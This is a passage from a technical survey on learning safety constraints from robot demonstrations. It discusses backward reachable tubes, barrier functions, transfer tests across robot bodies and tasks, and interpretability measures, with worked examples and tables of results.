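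$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

where $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the shares of time that the unconstrained policy and the expert spend in state $s$. If the shares are 2% and 1%, the output is 0.69. If the expert never visits the state, the output is infinite, and the learner forbids it. An expert who visits every state outside the tube and none inside it therefore produces a learned constraint equal to the tube, after a single round of the inference loop.

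The result depends on the kind of learner. Under Scobee and Sastry's likelihood formula, forbidding the tube rules out the same trajectories as forbidding the failure set, provided episodes are long enough for every inevitable crash to happen. The two constraints are therefore equally likely, and a penalty on restrictions would favour the failure set. However, their learner needs a model of the dynamics to identify which states lead to a crash.

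Stocking and colleagues tested a likelihood method of this kind on a simulated pendulum, with 100 candidate constraints, each covering a small range of angles and speeds. After nine demonstrations, the true constraint ranked among the five most likely. This fits the argument, although the learner couldn't have chosen the whole tube, because each candidate covered only one of these small ranges.

Other methods return even less than the failure set. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the dynamics and task cost are known, so any trajectory with a lower cost than an optimal expert's must violate the constraint somewhere. On a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped hazard, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible constraints, and adding the lower-cost trajectories reduced them to three.

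Their method marks a state as certainly unsafe only if every constraint that fits the data forbids it. They prove that these states all lie in the outermost layer of the failure set, no deeper than the system can move in one time step. For a car driving into a wall at 20 m/s with time steps of 0.1 seconds, this layer is the first 2 m of the wall. To reach a deeper state, the car would have to pass through another forbidden state first, and the data couldn't show which of the two made the trajectory unsafe.

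### Coverage and exact solvers

The theorem assumes a perfect classifier that can output infinity. A real network's outputs are finite, so someone has to choose a cutoff above which a state counts as forbidden, and the cutoff affects the size of the learned region.

The assumption about coverage is harder to meet. Qadri and colleagues meet it with an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so eventually visits every safe state. Human drivers don't do this. If the driver of the strong car never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the recordings will look just like those of the weak car driven at its limit, and the learner will forbid everything within 50 m at 20 m/s. The learned boundary then depends on the driver's habits as well as the car's brakes.

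Demonstrations of several tasks help, because the theorem still holds if together they visit every safe state. The recordings also have to be long enough. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) defines the tube as the states from which failure will happen within $T$ seconds despite the best control. With $T = 1$, the strong car's tube at 20 m/s extends only 16 m, the distance it covers in one second of full braking. An expert whose episodes end after one second has no reason to stay out of the remaining 9 m of the tube without a time limit.

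### An agile car and a clumsy one

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Each car's state was its position and heading, and its default forward speed was 0.6. The agile car's controls could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and the non-agile car's by up to 0.7. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

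The tubes differ because a car that faces the obstacle has to reverse faster than the disturbance pushes it forward. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is fast enough, but the non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1. The agile car's tube is therefore close to the obstacle itself, while the non-agile car's is clearly larger.

For each car, the researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They learned the constraints with the method from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They limited its output to between −1 and 1 and counted a state as forbidden if its value was above 0.6. They then computed the true tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. The learned regions looked like the computed tubes, and the non-agile car's region was larger.

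Poor coverage would also produce a larger region, because a less agile car takes wider turns and leaves more safe states near the obstacle unvisited. Precision and recall could help separate the two explanations. The paper reports both, along with accuracy and the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), averaged over three seeds. The text presents these scores as evidence that the method recovers the tube, but the caption describes them as comparisons with the true failure set.

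The difference matters because the two comparisons test opposite claims. If a learner has recovered the non-agile car's tube, its precision should be high against the tube and low against the failure set. High precision against the failure set would mean that the learner had found the obstacle but left out most of the tube. Until it is clear which set the researchers used, the resemblance between the maps is the better evidence for their theory, but it comes from one obstacle and one type of vehicle.

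The experiment also suggests why earlier researchers rarely noticed the tube. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers commonly test constraint learning on agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same.

### Barrier functions from demonstrations

For some purposes, the tube is more useful than the failure set. A safety filter is a program that checks a controller's actions and changes them as little as possible to keep the system safe. To do this, it has to act before failure becomes inevitable. Many filters use a control barrier function $B(s)$, which is zero or positive in the states the filter permits. In each of these states, some available action must satisfy

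$$\dot B+\alpha B\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. $B$ may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero.

For the braking cars, $B=x-v^2/2b$ works as a barrier function. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the weak car at 20 m/s can drive freely until it is 90 m from the wall. The filter requires braking of at least 2 m/s² at 70 m and the full 4 m/s² at 50 m. The plain distance to the wall wouldn't work as a barrier function, because braking doesn't change the car's speed instantly. For a car 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s, no action would satisfy the condition.

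In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use the tube result to learn such a function. They learn a constraint from demonstrations, use it to label simulated states, and train a neural barrier function on the labels. The table compares this function with one trained on true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the region the expert visited as unsafe. Each entry gives the collision rate, then the share of runs that reached the goal.

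| System | Learned labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0%; 81% | 0%; 86% | 0%; 10% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%; 99.8% | 0.6%; 99.4% | 5%; 95% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8%; 97.6% | 0.3%; 99.6% | 69%; 6% |
| Quadrotor | 17%; 77% | 1.5%; 98% | 75%; 0% |

Learned labels worked about as well as true ones on the pendulum but much worse on the quadrotor. A shortcut in training caused part of the quadrotor gap. Without it, the collision rate with learned labels fell from 17% to 9%, still six times the rate with true labels.

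The robot that can stop at once gives the cleanest test of coverage, because its tube is the same as its failure set. The learned constraint correctly included the obstacle but, as the researchers had expected, it also forbade open space that the demonstrations hadn't covered, far from the obstacle. Performance was also sensitive to the cutoff, which they set from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the system. They suggest choosing the cutoff on validation data, but measuring collisions there requires knowing what counts as a collision.

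A learned barrier can be far from a tube. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) trains a barrier function to separate an expert's states, assumed safe, from the learner's, assumed unsafe. When a simulated vehicle drove through empty space, the barrier function was positive around the expert's path and negative elsewhere. There were no obstacles, so the failure set and the tube were both empty, and the boundary showed only where the expert had been.

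Vishwakarma and colleagues report that in later tests, first in simulation and then on a real robot, the method generalised to obstacle layouts the vehicle hadn't seen during training. Such a result shows that a barrier function can respond to new obstacles, but not that it would suit a vehicle with weaker brakes.

### Using one car's constraint on the other

If the strong car inherits the weak car's constraint, then at 20 m/s it has to start braking 50 m from the wall, although 25 m would be enough. The constraint is safe but over-restrictive. This might matter little on an open road, but in a car park or a narrow street the car might have to crawl or be unable to reach its goal.

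In the other direction, the result depends on how the weak car uses the constraint. A program that only checks whether the current state is forbidden flags nothing until the car is 25 m from the wall. Even with full braking from there, the weak car hits the wall at 14 m/s. The strong car's barrier function fails similarly. At 30 m and 20 m/s, with the same $\alpha$ as before, it requires braking of 7 m/s², which the weak car can't deliver.

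A planner that looks ahead using the weak car's dynamics avoids this. It has to start braking at 50 m to stay out of the forbidden states until the car stops, just as it would if it were given only the wall's position. Reinforcement learning can find the same solution by trial and error, because braking too late leads to a penalty later in the episode.

Qadri and colleagues agree that nothing is lost when the constraint comes from a robot so agile that its tube equals the failure set. However, they conclude that a constraint from a moderately agile robot would make a clumsier one too cautious. This doesn't follow if one tube contains the other, as they assume. Call the source robot's tube $T_b$ and the clumsier robot's own tube $T_a$, so that $F\subseteq T_b\subseteq T_a$. Enlarging a set that a robot must avoid can't shrink the resulting tube, which gives

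$$T_a=\mathrm{BRT}_a(F)\subseteq \mathrm{BRT}_a(T_b)\subseteq \mathrm{BRT}_a(T_a)=T_a.$$

The last equality holds because a robot outside $T_a$ can always stay outside it. So the clumsier robot has to avoid exactly the states it would have avoided anyway.

The argument fails when each robot is better at something different. Suppose one robot can stop in 25 m but can't steer, while another needs 50 m to stop but can swerve around a pole from 15 m away. The first robot's constraint would forbid the second from being 20 m from the pole, even though it could still get past safely.

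### Transferring a constraint or a corrected reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about transferring a learned cost function, but they compare it with a different alternative, transferring a reward correction. This correction is a penalty added to the task reward to make the expert's behaviour optimal. As in the earlier example of two paths, the rewards of a new task can outweigh a fixed penalty but not a hard constraint.

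The paper proves that a transferred hard constraint keeps the agent out of state-action pairs that are forbidden and, in both the old and new environments, more rewarding than the expert's choice. The guarantee doesn't extend to soft constraints, because a positive budget allows some visits to costly states, and different dynamics can change the total cost of those visits. Even then, the learned cost doesn't depend on the new reward, which the paper presents as an advantage over a correction.

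They also bound how much performance a transferred constraint can lose when the true constraint is the same in both environments. In a version of the problem with a bonus for randomness, the loss is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\tfrac12\,q^2\sin^2\theta,\ \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma_R}\Big\}.$$

Here $q$ measures the error in the learned cost, ignoring differences due to shaping, and $\theta$ measures how different the dynamics are. The term $\varepsilon_1$ is an upper bound on the loss with the new reward but the old dynamics. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma_R$ depend on the problem. If the dynamics are identical, $\theta$ is zero and only the second term remains. Reducing $\theta$ from 30° to 6° makes the first term 23 times smaller.

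This is consistent with the tube argument. In the braking example, being within 25 m of the wall at 20 m/s is unsafe for both cars, and the safety guarantee concerns this kind of shared hazard. At the same speed, states between 25 m and 50 m are dangerous only for the weak car. If the constraint comes from the weak car, the strong car stays safe but loses reward, which the performance bound allows because the dynamics differ. If it comes from the strong car, the guarantee doesn't cover those states, and the weak car has to plan ahead to avoid them.

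The experiments hardly test the tube argument. Yue, Wang and colleagues used four small grid-worlds in which the agent took a random action 5% of the time during learning and 10% after transfer. They also raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15. In the new environments, the corrected rewards led to unsafe policies, while the transferred costs led to safe ones that earned about as much as the expert.

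More frequent random actions don't change which moves are possible, so a worst-case tube stays the same. A higher goal reward can also outweigh a fixed penalty even when the dynamics don't change. The experiments therefore support the comparison with corrected rewards, but they don't show what happens when a robot can no longer stop in time.

### Removing the dynamics from the constraint

One remedy is to define the constraint using features that don't depend on the dynamics. Suppose the learner is given the weak car's distance from the wall but not its speed. When the car parks, it passes within 10 m of the wall at 5 m/s, which is safe because it needs only about 3 m to stop. The learned constraint must therefore permit a distance of 10 m. With enough recordings of slow driving, the forbidden region shrinks to the wall itself, and any other car can use this constraint with a planner that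 accounts for that car's brakes.

The same choice can make things worse if all the recordings show fast traffic. If no car ever comes within 50 m of the wall, the learner forbids that whole stretch at every speed, which is more restrictive than the tube. Distance alone also can't express a rule about speed. Qadri and colleagues also require that the new robot be able to reproduce the expert's behaviour as measured by those features.

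*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that knows enough about the demonstrator can recover an obstacle's position directly. The learner observes both the action a robot planned and the action its safety filter allowed. The difference between the two actions gives the obstacle's direction, and the filter's rule gives its distance.

For example, suppose a robot on a line moves from position 0 to 1 after its filter shortens a longer step. Its barrier function is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre $\theta$ minus a squared safety radius of 1, and the filter lets this value fall by at most 37.5% per step. At the limit,

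$$(1-\theta)^2-1=0.625\,(\theta^2-1),$$

which has the solutions 5 and 0.33. The filter slowed the robot's forward motion, so the obstacle must be ahead, at 5. Another robot could use this position whatever its brakes are like. But the observer had to know the robot's planned action, dynamics, filter and safety radius, and ordinary demonstrations reveal little of this.

CF-KKT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, could also learn the constraint without including the tube, because of how it selects simulated alternatives to the expert's path. In theory, an alternative that ends in a state with no safe way out has a value of minus infinity, so the method never selects it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Every alternative it does select must break the constraint itself, not just enter the tube.

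In practice, the method estimates future reward from the expert's recordings, which contain no doomed states, so an alternative trajectory that ends in the tube can look attractive. Training also raises the average cost along that whole trajectory, including the approach to the obstacle, so the learned constraint can still include part of the tube.

As another remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that every one of these constraints forbids, though they leave this for future work. If a third car brakes at 16 m/s², the three tubes at 20 m/s extend 50, 25 and 12.5 m, so their intersection extends 12.5 m. When the tubes are nested, the intersection is only as close to the failure set as the most agile robot's tube.

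Intersecting learned constraints also makes missed hazards more common. If each of five constraints wrongly forbids 20% of safe states, independently of the others, their intersection forbids only 0.03% of safe states. But if each independently misses 5% of real hazards, the intersection misses 23%. Evaluators should measure recall after combining the constraints, because precision will almost certainly improve even though more hazards are missed.

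Even with an accurate failure set, the new robot must still compute its own backward reachable tube or learn to avoid it. The grid for Qadri and colleagues' car had 8 million cells for three state variables. At the same resolution, six variables would need 64 trillion cells.

### What an evaluation should report

A precision or recall score for a learned constraint means little unless the reader knows which set the constraint was compared with. Suppose the wall is 10 m thick and a learner recovers each car's tube perfectly. Counting only states at 20 m/s, the learned constraints cover 35 m and 60 m of road, including the wall. Each entry below gives precision, then recall.

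| Learned from | Against the failure set | Against the strong car's tube | Against the weak car's tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong car | 0.29; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 0.58 |
| Weak car | 0.17; 1 | 0.58; 1 | 1; 1 |

Both learners score poorly when their constraints are compared with the failure set. Comparing each constraint with the demonstrator's own tube shows that the learning worked, and comparing it with the other car's tube shows what would go wrong after a transfer. In this last comparison, low precision means needless caution, and low recall means that checking the current state won't be enough. Authors who can compute the tubes should report all three comparisons, along with each robot's control limits and the assumed disturbances, which are needed to reproduce the tubes.

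Evaluations should report scores separately for different speeds. Measured against the failure set, the constraint from the weak car has a precision of 1 at a standstill, 0.44 at 10 m/s and 0.17 at 20 m/s. An average over all speeds would depend mostly on the range of speeds in the test. The maze overlap scores of Zhang and colleagues cover only zero velocity, where the tube and the failure set are the same.

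Researchers should also state whether the constraint guided training, planning or only a check of the current state, since the weak car stops safely in the first two cases and crashes in the third. A map of the states the demonstrations visited would help readers judge whether a forbidden region reflects the robot's limits or only where the expert never went. A simple control is to repeat the learning with the same starts and goals but no obstacle. Any region the learner still forbids can't be part of a backward reachable tube.

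## Transfer tests across robot bodies and tasks

A transfer test checks whether a learned constraint still works on a robot with different limbs or sensors, or on a different task. The experimenter learns a constraint from one robot and task, called the source, and uses it to train a policy for a different robot or task, called the target. The experimenter then scores the policy against the target's true constraint.

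### How to build a transfer test

A transferred constraint can use only inputs that the source and target share. A constraint on the angle of an ant robot's knee can't be evaluated on a wheeled robot, which has no knees. The choice of inputs also gives the learner information about the constraint, because a researcher who keeps only position rules out constraints on speed or posture.

The learned cost function, its cutoff and its budget should stay frozen. An experimenter who adjusts the budget on the target until the violations look acceptable is using the true constraint, which a real user wouldn't have. The policy starts from scratch. In a Lagrangian method, the weight $\lambda$ does too, because the target's rewards may be on a different scale.

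A transfer test needs a policy trained with a constraint learned on the target itself, in addition to the ignorant and informed agents from the standard test. The figures here are invented.

| Constraint used in training | Return | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% |
| The true constraint | 80 | 5% |
| Learned on the target | 72 | 10% |
| Transferred from the source | 36 | 2% |

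The transferred constraint lowers return by 44 points compared with the true constraint. A constraint learned directly on the target lowers it by 8, so the transfer accounts for the other 36.

A test should also change one thing at a time. If both the body and the task differ, either could explain a poor result.

### An ant, a broken ant and a point

Anwar and colleagues introduced transfer tests for learned constraints. They learned a constraint from demonstrations by a four-legged ant robot that was rewarded for moving away from the origin but not allowed below −3 on the x axis. They then applied it to the same ant with two legs disabled and to a point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. About 40% of that circle lies in the forbidden region, so the constraint matters for the new task.

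The baselines for inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) were a plain classifier, trained to tell the expert's behaviour from an unconstrained agent's, and GAIL-Constraint, a method adapted from imitation learning. On the original simulated ant robot, ICRL and GAIL-Constraint both reached the expert's level, while the plain classifier did much worse.

After the transfer, only ICRL's constraint produced expert-level policies. With either baseline's constraint, the new robots never violated the true constraint, but they earned less reward than an agent trained with no constraint, even though that agent lost all its later reward because scored episodes ended at the first violation.

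The original test didn't reveal this because a constraint can do well on it by permitting little beyond what the expert did. The point robot has to pass through places the ant never visited. The broken ant can't walk as the expert did, so a constraint that permits only the expert's postures may forbid almost every movement it can make.

In the earlier 100-cell grid, the constraint that forbids 80 cells would keep the robot from reaching a new goal that lay behind cells the expert never entered. The constraint that forbids only 4 cells might let the robot enter a hazard. A transfer test can therefore reveal over-restriction through lost reward, and missed hazards through violations.

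Anwar and colleagues report the transfer results as training curves averaged over five seeds, without a table, and they didn't learn a constraint on either target for comparison. For the point robot, they also retrained every constraint using only the ant's x and y position, because the other inputs describe the ant's body. The point robot therefore received a different constraint from the one that had done well on the original ant. The true constraint was on position, so the reduced inputs happened to suit it.

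### Point and Car, Goal and Push

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, vary the body and the task separately. Their Point robot turns and drives forwards or backwards, while their Car has two independently driven wheels that it must coordinate. In the Goal task the robot drives to a location while avoiding hazards, and in the Push task it pushes a box there. Both robots have the same 20 inputs (acceleration, velocity and 16 hazard sensors), so a constraint can be transferred between them unchanged.

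For each of the four combinations of robot and task, they learned a constraint by fitting a decision tree to the expert's behaviour. They then used each constraint to train agents on all four combinations. Each entry gives the reward, then the true cost, averaged over ten runs.

| Constraint learned from | Point, Goal | Car, Goal | Point, Push | Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9; 27.9 | 4.9; 35.1 | 0.6; 54.5 | 0.7; 47.4 |
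| Car, Goal | 12.2; 41.0 | 15.1; 33.7 | 0.9; 50.3 | 0.7; 48.7 |
| Point, Push | 0.5; 4.5 | 0.1; 6.5 | 0.6; 26.2 | 0.4; 18.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1; 13.9 | 0.3; 14.4 | 0.5; 25.7 | 0.5; 24.6 |

Two ratios make the table easier to read. The paper doesn't compute them, but they follow from its figures. If $R_B(\hat c)$ and $C_B(\hat c)$ are the reward and true cost on target $B$ of a policy trained under constraint $\hat c$, then for a constraint $\hat c_A$ learned on source $A$,

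$$\text{reward kept}=\frac{R_B(\hat c_A)}{R_B(\hat c_B)},\qquad \text{cost ratio}=\frac{C_B(\hat c_A)}{C_B(\hat c_B)}.$$

| Transfer | Reward kept | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Car to Point, both on Goal | 88% | 1.47 |
| Point to Car, both on Goal | 32% | 1.04 |
| Car to Point, both on Push | 83% | 0.98 |
| Point to Car, both on Push | 80% | 0.76 |
| Push to Goal (four pairs) | 1–4% | 0.16–0.50 |
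| Goal to Push (four pairs) | 100–150% | 1.9–2.1 |

On the Goal task, the Point kept most of its reward with the Car's constraint, but its cost rose by almost half. If the paper's error figures are standard deviations between runs, the drop in reward from 13.9 to 12.2 could be due to chance, but the rise in cost is too large for that. With the Point's constraint, the Car lost two thirds of its reward and its cost hardly changed. This may be because the Point's constraint includes limits on speed and acceleration that reflect how the Point moves.

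Constraints learned on Push kept costs low on Goal but left almost no reward. Baert and colleagues examined the learned rules and concluded that Push constraints are too restrictive for Goal, while Goal constraints are too lenient for Push. Poor demonstrations may partly explain this. Even with the true constraint, their training algorithm barely learned to push the box, so the Push demonstrations came from robots that rarely succeeded. Constraints learned from those demonstrations may forbid much of what a robot must do to succeed.

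### Weaknesses of the ratio

A high reward ratio can result from a constraint that is too weak. On Push, the Goal constraints kept at least 100% of the reward at about twice the cost. A constraint that forbids nothing might keep just as much reward, so the reward ratio should always be reported with the cost.

The ratio is also unreliable when the target's reward is small. The 140% for the Car on Push is 0.7 divided by 0.5, and rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from 118% to 167%.

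Adding a constant to the reward also changes the ratio. If every return on the Car's Goal task were 10 points higher, the Point's constraint would keep 59% of the reward instead of 32%, even though the robots would behave identically. Subtracting the return of a robot that stands still from both returns before dividing would fix this.

Dividing the return under a transferred constraint by the return under one learned on the target can mislead when learning on the target goes badly. Suppose the true constraint allows a return of 20, a constraint learned on the target gives 4, and a transferred one gives 3. The ratio is 75%, although both learned constraints lose most of the return that the true one allows. Dividing by the return under the true constraint gives 15%, so a paper should report both ratios.

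Averages over many transfers are also misleading. The 12 transfers keep 68% of the reward on average, but constraints from Push prevent the Goal task, and constraints from Goal double the cost of Push. If a transfer had to keep 80% of the reward without raising the cost, only the two between robots on Push would pass, and neither robot did Push well to begin with.

### Removing the task from the constraint

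A learned constraint may fail on a new task because it includes part of the old task. Suppose a robot always carries its tray to the right, and the learner adds a cost of 0.1 for every step to the left. This does no harm on the old task, but if a new task puts the goal 30 steps to the robot's left, a safe trip there incurs a cost of 3.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to separate the two. They learn one overall reward $r$ that explains the demonstrations, then split it into a task reward and a remainder, which serves as the constraint:

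$$r=r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{rest}}.$$

The task reward can depend only on features the user has listed, such as distance to the goal. Among such rewards, the method looks for the one whose policy is closest to the policy for $r$, so that the task reward explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible. On a new task, the user replaces $r_{\text{task}}$ and keeps $r_{\text{rest}}$. No step may then have a higher cost than the highest-cost step in the demonstrations, so one bad demonstrated step loosens the limit for every later task.

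One set of tests keeps the same robot and changes its surroundings. In the main test, the robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15°. The learner saw 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the researchers then tested it in 6,000 simulated environments with three types of object. Half of the environments used start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half used random ones. In two other tasks, a robot had to follow a wall at a set distance or wipe a surface with enough force, and each test used 100 new curves.

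The method succeeded in up to 89.1% of tray-carrying trials, and Jang and colleagues report that its largest lead over ICRL was 72%. If both figures describe the same condition, ICRL's success rate was 17% (if the lead is in percentage points) or 52% (if it is relative). ICRL and two other methods did about equally well with start and goal positions like the demonstrated ones, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. As with the ant, tests close to the demonstrations didn't reveal the problem. The researchers also ran the method on a real robot arm, which carried a T-shaped object after demonstrations with a bar, but they don't report a success rate there.

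They also propose checking directly for leftover task information by measuring the correlation between the learned constraint and the true task reward. Across 100 simulated reaching environments, this correlation was near zero for their method and high for the others. Random noise would also have a correlation near zero, so they report the correlation with the true constraint too, which was highest for their method. When hazards are close to the goal, even the true constraint correlates with the task reward, so that correlation is a fair benchmark for the learned constraint.

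### One constraint from many tasks

Demonstrations of several tasks can also prevent over-restriction, because a place that looks forbidden in one task may be on the route in another. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* tests this with an ant robot in a maze whose walls it can walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks each have a different goal and two possible starting points.

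A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed. Training a single constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the policies matched the expert's reward and violations on every task.

However, the learner had expert data for all ten tasks, so the experiment did not test it on a new one. The experiment could easily have added such a test by holding out each task in turn, learning from the other nine, and testing on the one held out.

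The claim about new tasks depends on a theorem that assumes they come from the same distribution as the old ones. The theorem's guarantee is weak at this scale. With 1,000 candidate constraints and 95% confidence, limiting its error term to 0.1 would take at least 530 tasks, and the guarantee would still allow 0.3 more violations per step than the expert commits. The paper also gives a condition for identifying the constraint exactly, but it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 400 for a maze of 100 cells with four moves.

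### Convex safe sets

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* takes a more cautious approach, which doesn't require knowing what each demonstrator wanted. It describes a policy by its average features, such as how long it speeds and how long it follows too closely. If every constraint limits a weighted sum of these averages, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. The safe set $S$ contains every policy whose average features $f(\pi)$ match a mixture of the demonstrated ones:

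$$S=\Big\{\pi:\ f(\pi)=\sum_{i}w_i\,f(\pi_i),\ \ w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i=1\Big\}.$$

If one safe driver speeds for 4 seconds per trip and follows too closely for 1 second, and another speeds for 1 second and follows too closely for 4, then a policy that averages 2.5 seconds of each must also be safe. A policy that averages 1 second of each looks safer but is outside the learned safe set, because the learner doesn't assume that less of a feature is better. A third safe demonstration with no speeding or close following would add that policy to the set.

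A new policy can qualify as safe without copying any demonstration, as long as its average feature values match permitted ones. The safety guarantee also holds when the dynamics change, provided the features and their limits stay the same, because the limits apply to the averages themselves. However, a clumsier robot may be unable to achieve any of the permitted averages.

The paper tests transfer in 10 × 10 grid-worlds with 100 random seeds, first by moving the goals and then by changing the chance of a random action from 20% to zero. The method stayed safe in both tests, while policies based on inverse reinforcement learning broke the constraints even in the original setting. An idealised imitator, which reused the best demonstrated policy, did exactly as well as the method when only the goals moved but became unsafe when the dynamics changed.

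In a driving simulator, the learner saw only left and right turns at a junction and then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among very defensive drivers and then had to drive among very aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. When the training algorithm couldn't find a policy in the safe set, the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction and earned nothing. Stopping avoids violations without completing the task. If a method used the default in 40% of runs and earned 10 in the rest, it would average 6 without a violation. The share of runs that use the default should therefore be reported with the return and violation scores, and the paper does report it.

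The paper also proves that a single penalty that works for two tasks may not exist. In the earlier example of a fast and a slow route, the penalty on the fast route had to be 6, but it would have to be 16 if a new task gave a reward of 20 for that route instead of 10. The multi-task maze method avoids this by scaling its learned cost separately for each task.

### Safety across robot arms in 2026

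*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) is the largest recent test across bodies, with five simulated two-armed robots. It trains one safety filter for several robots by giving the filter each robot's link positions, velocities and structure. The paper supplies the failure set, which is contact with an added obstacle, so the filter learns each robot's tube and doesn't have to infer the constraint from demonstrations.

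Each filter was trained on four of the five robots and tested on all five, with 50 episodes for each of five tasks. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision. The third column is the average for the four filters whose training included the given robot.

| Robot | No filter | Robot in training | Robot held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
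| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Mean | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

On average, robots held out of training got 59% of the reduction in collisions that they got when included, but results varied widely between robots. Holding out the Aloha more than tripled its collision rate, while the UR5 did better when held out. Tabbara and colleagues consider the Franka the clearest test because it has seven joints per arm and the others have six. Its improvement from 66.0% to 60.4% is only 14 episodes out of 250 and could be chance, as could the Piper's deterioration.

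The filter also reduced task success, from 32.2% to 23.7% on training robots and 29.4% on held-out ones. It intervened less often on the held-out robots, which may explain their higher success and additional collisions. The filter relies on an existing vision and robot-state model, whose training may have included the held-out robots.

Other researchers keep the safety calculation separate for each robot. Tabbara and colleagues describe two other methods from 2026, EmbodiSteer and Any-Body Guard, that compute collisions from each robot's geometry while it runs. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, argue that robots can share a predictive model, but stopping distance, size, joint limits and the steepest safe slope must stay specific to each machine. Robots could still share a failure set under this arrangement.

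*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes combining constraints from several robots, which requires choosing which robots to record. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the equivalent choice for rewards. Its method first collects demonstrations under each of the available dynamics, then chooses the dynamics that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward. The choice would also matter for constraints, because a second car with almost the same brakes as the first would add little information about where the wall is.

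## Whether people can read a learned constraint

Baert and colleagues could explain some of their transfer results by reading the learned rules. They found that the constraints learned from box-pushing were too strict for driving to a goal. Most learned constraints are neural networks, which people can't read this way.

Papers call a constraint interpretable when the researchers can draw the region it forbids, when they can write it as a rule, or when they have shown that people can use it to predict or correct the agent.

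| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| People can see the forbidden region | Whether the picture leaves out inputs that affect the constraint |
| People can read the rule | Number of clauses and comparisons, and agreement between the rule and the model it explains |
| People can use it | Accuracy at predicting what the agent may do, and the share of planted errors they find |

Agreement is the share of states that the rule and the network classify the same way. A rule that forbids nothing can score well on agreement, as it can on squared error over a grid, so precision and recall against the network are worth reporting too.

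To test whether people notice errors, an experimenter alters some of the rules, for example by deleting a clause, and asks people which rules are faulty. Suppose a reader approves 80% of the sound rules and catches 30% of the faulty ones. If one rule in ten is faulty, the reader judges 75% of the rules correctly but misses 70% of the faulty ones. Accuracy on sound rules and accuracy on faulty rules should therefore be reported separately.

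### Pictures of the forbidden region

A map can show the whole constraint in a small grid-world. Liu and colleagues drew such maps for 7 × 7 grids, which is how they found that most learned constraints covered too much. Their simulated robots have too many inputs for a map, so they used partial dependence plots. For a feature $x$, such as position, the plot shows

$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat c(x,u_i),$$

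where $u_i$ contains all the other features of recorded state $i$. The plot shows how the average learned cost changes with $x$.

Averaging the cost over recorded states can hide how it depends on variables that aren't plotted. The strong car in the braking example needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s and 6.25 m from 10 m/s. If half the recorded states have each speed, a perfectly learned tube has an average cost of 0.5 at 15 m from the wall. A reader can't tell from the plot whether the network outputs a cost near 0.5 at both speeds or a cost of 1 at 20 m/s and 0 at 10 m/s.

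Liu and colleagues wrote the true constraint, so they knew which features it uses and plotted only those. Without that knowledge, someone checking the ant's constraint would have to look through 113 plots.

### Boxes around the expert's behaviour

Baert and colleagues learn the constraint directly as a rule, so it needs no separate explanation. They describe each step of the demonstrations by features such as position or speed and fit a one-class decision tree, which learns from safe examples alone. At each branch, the algorithm estimates where the data is concentrated along each feature, divides the feature's range into intervals around those concentrations, and splits on the feature that separates the data most cleanly. The finished tree defines a set of boxes around the expert's behaviour, and the constraint forbids everything outside them.

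In one example, a robot must get from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9), but a hazard blocks the direct route. The expert goes right and then up. The tree fits one box around each leg of the trip. The method then converts the space outside the boxes into a formula with six clauses, and the robot violates the constraint if any clause is true.

| Clause | After pruning |
|---|---|
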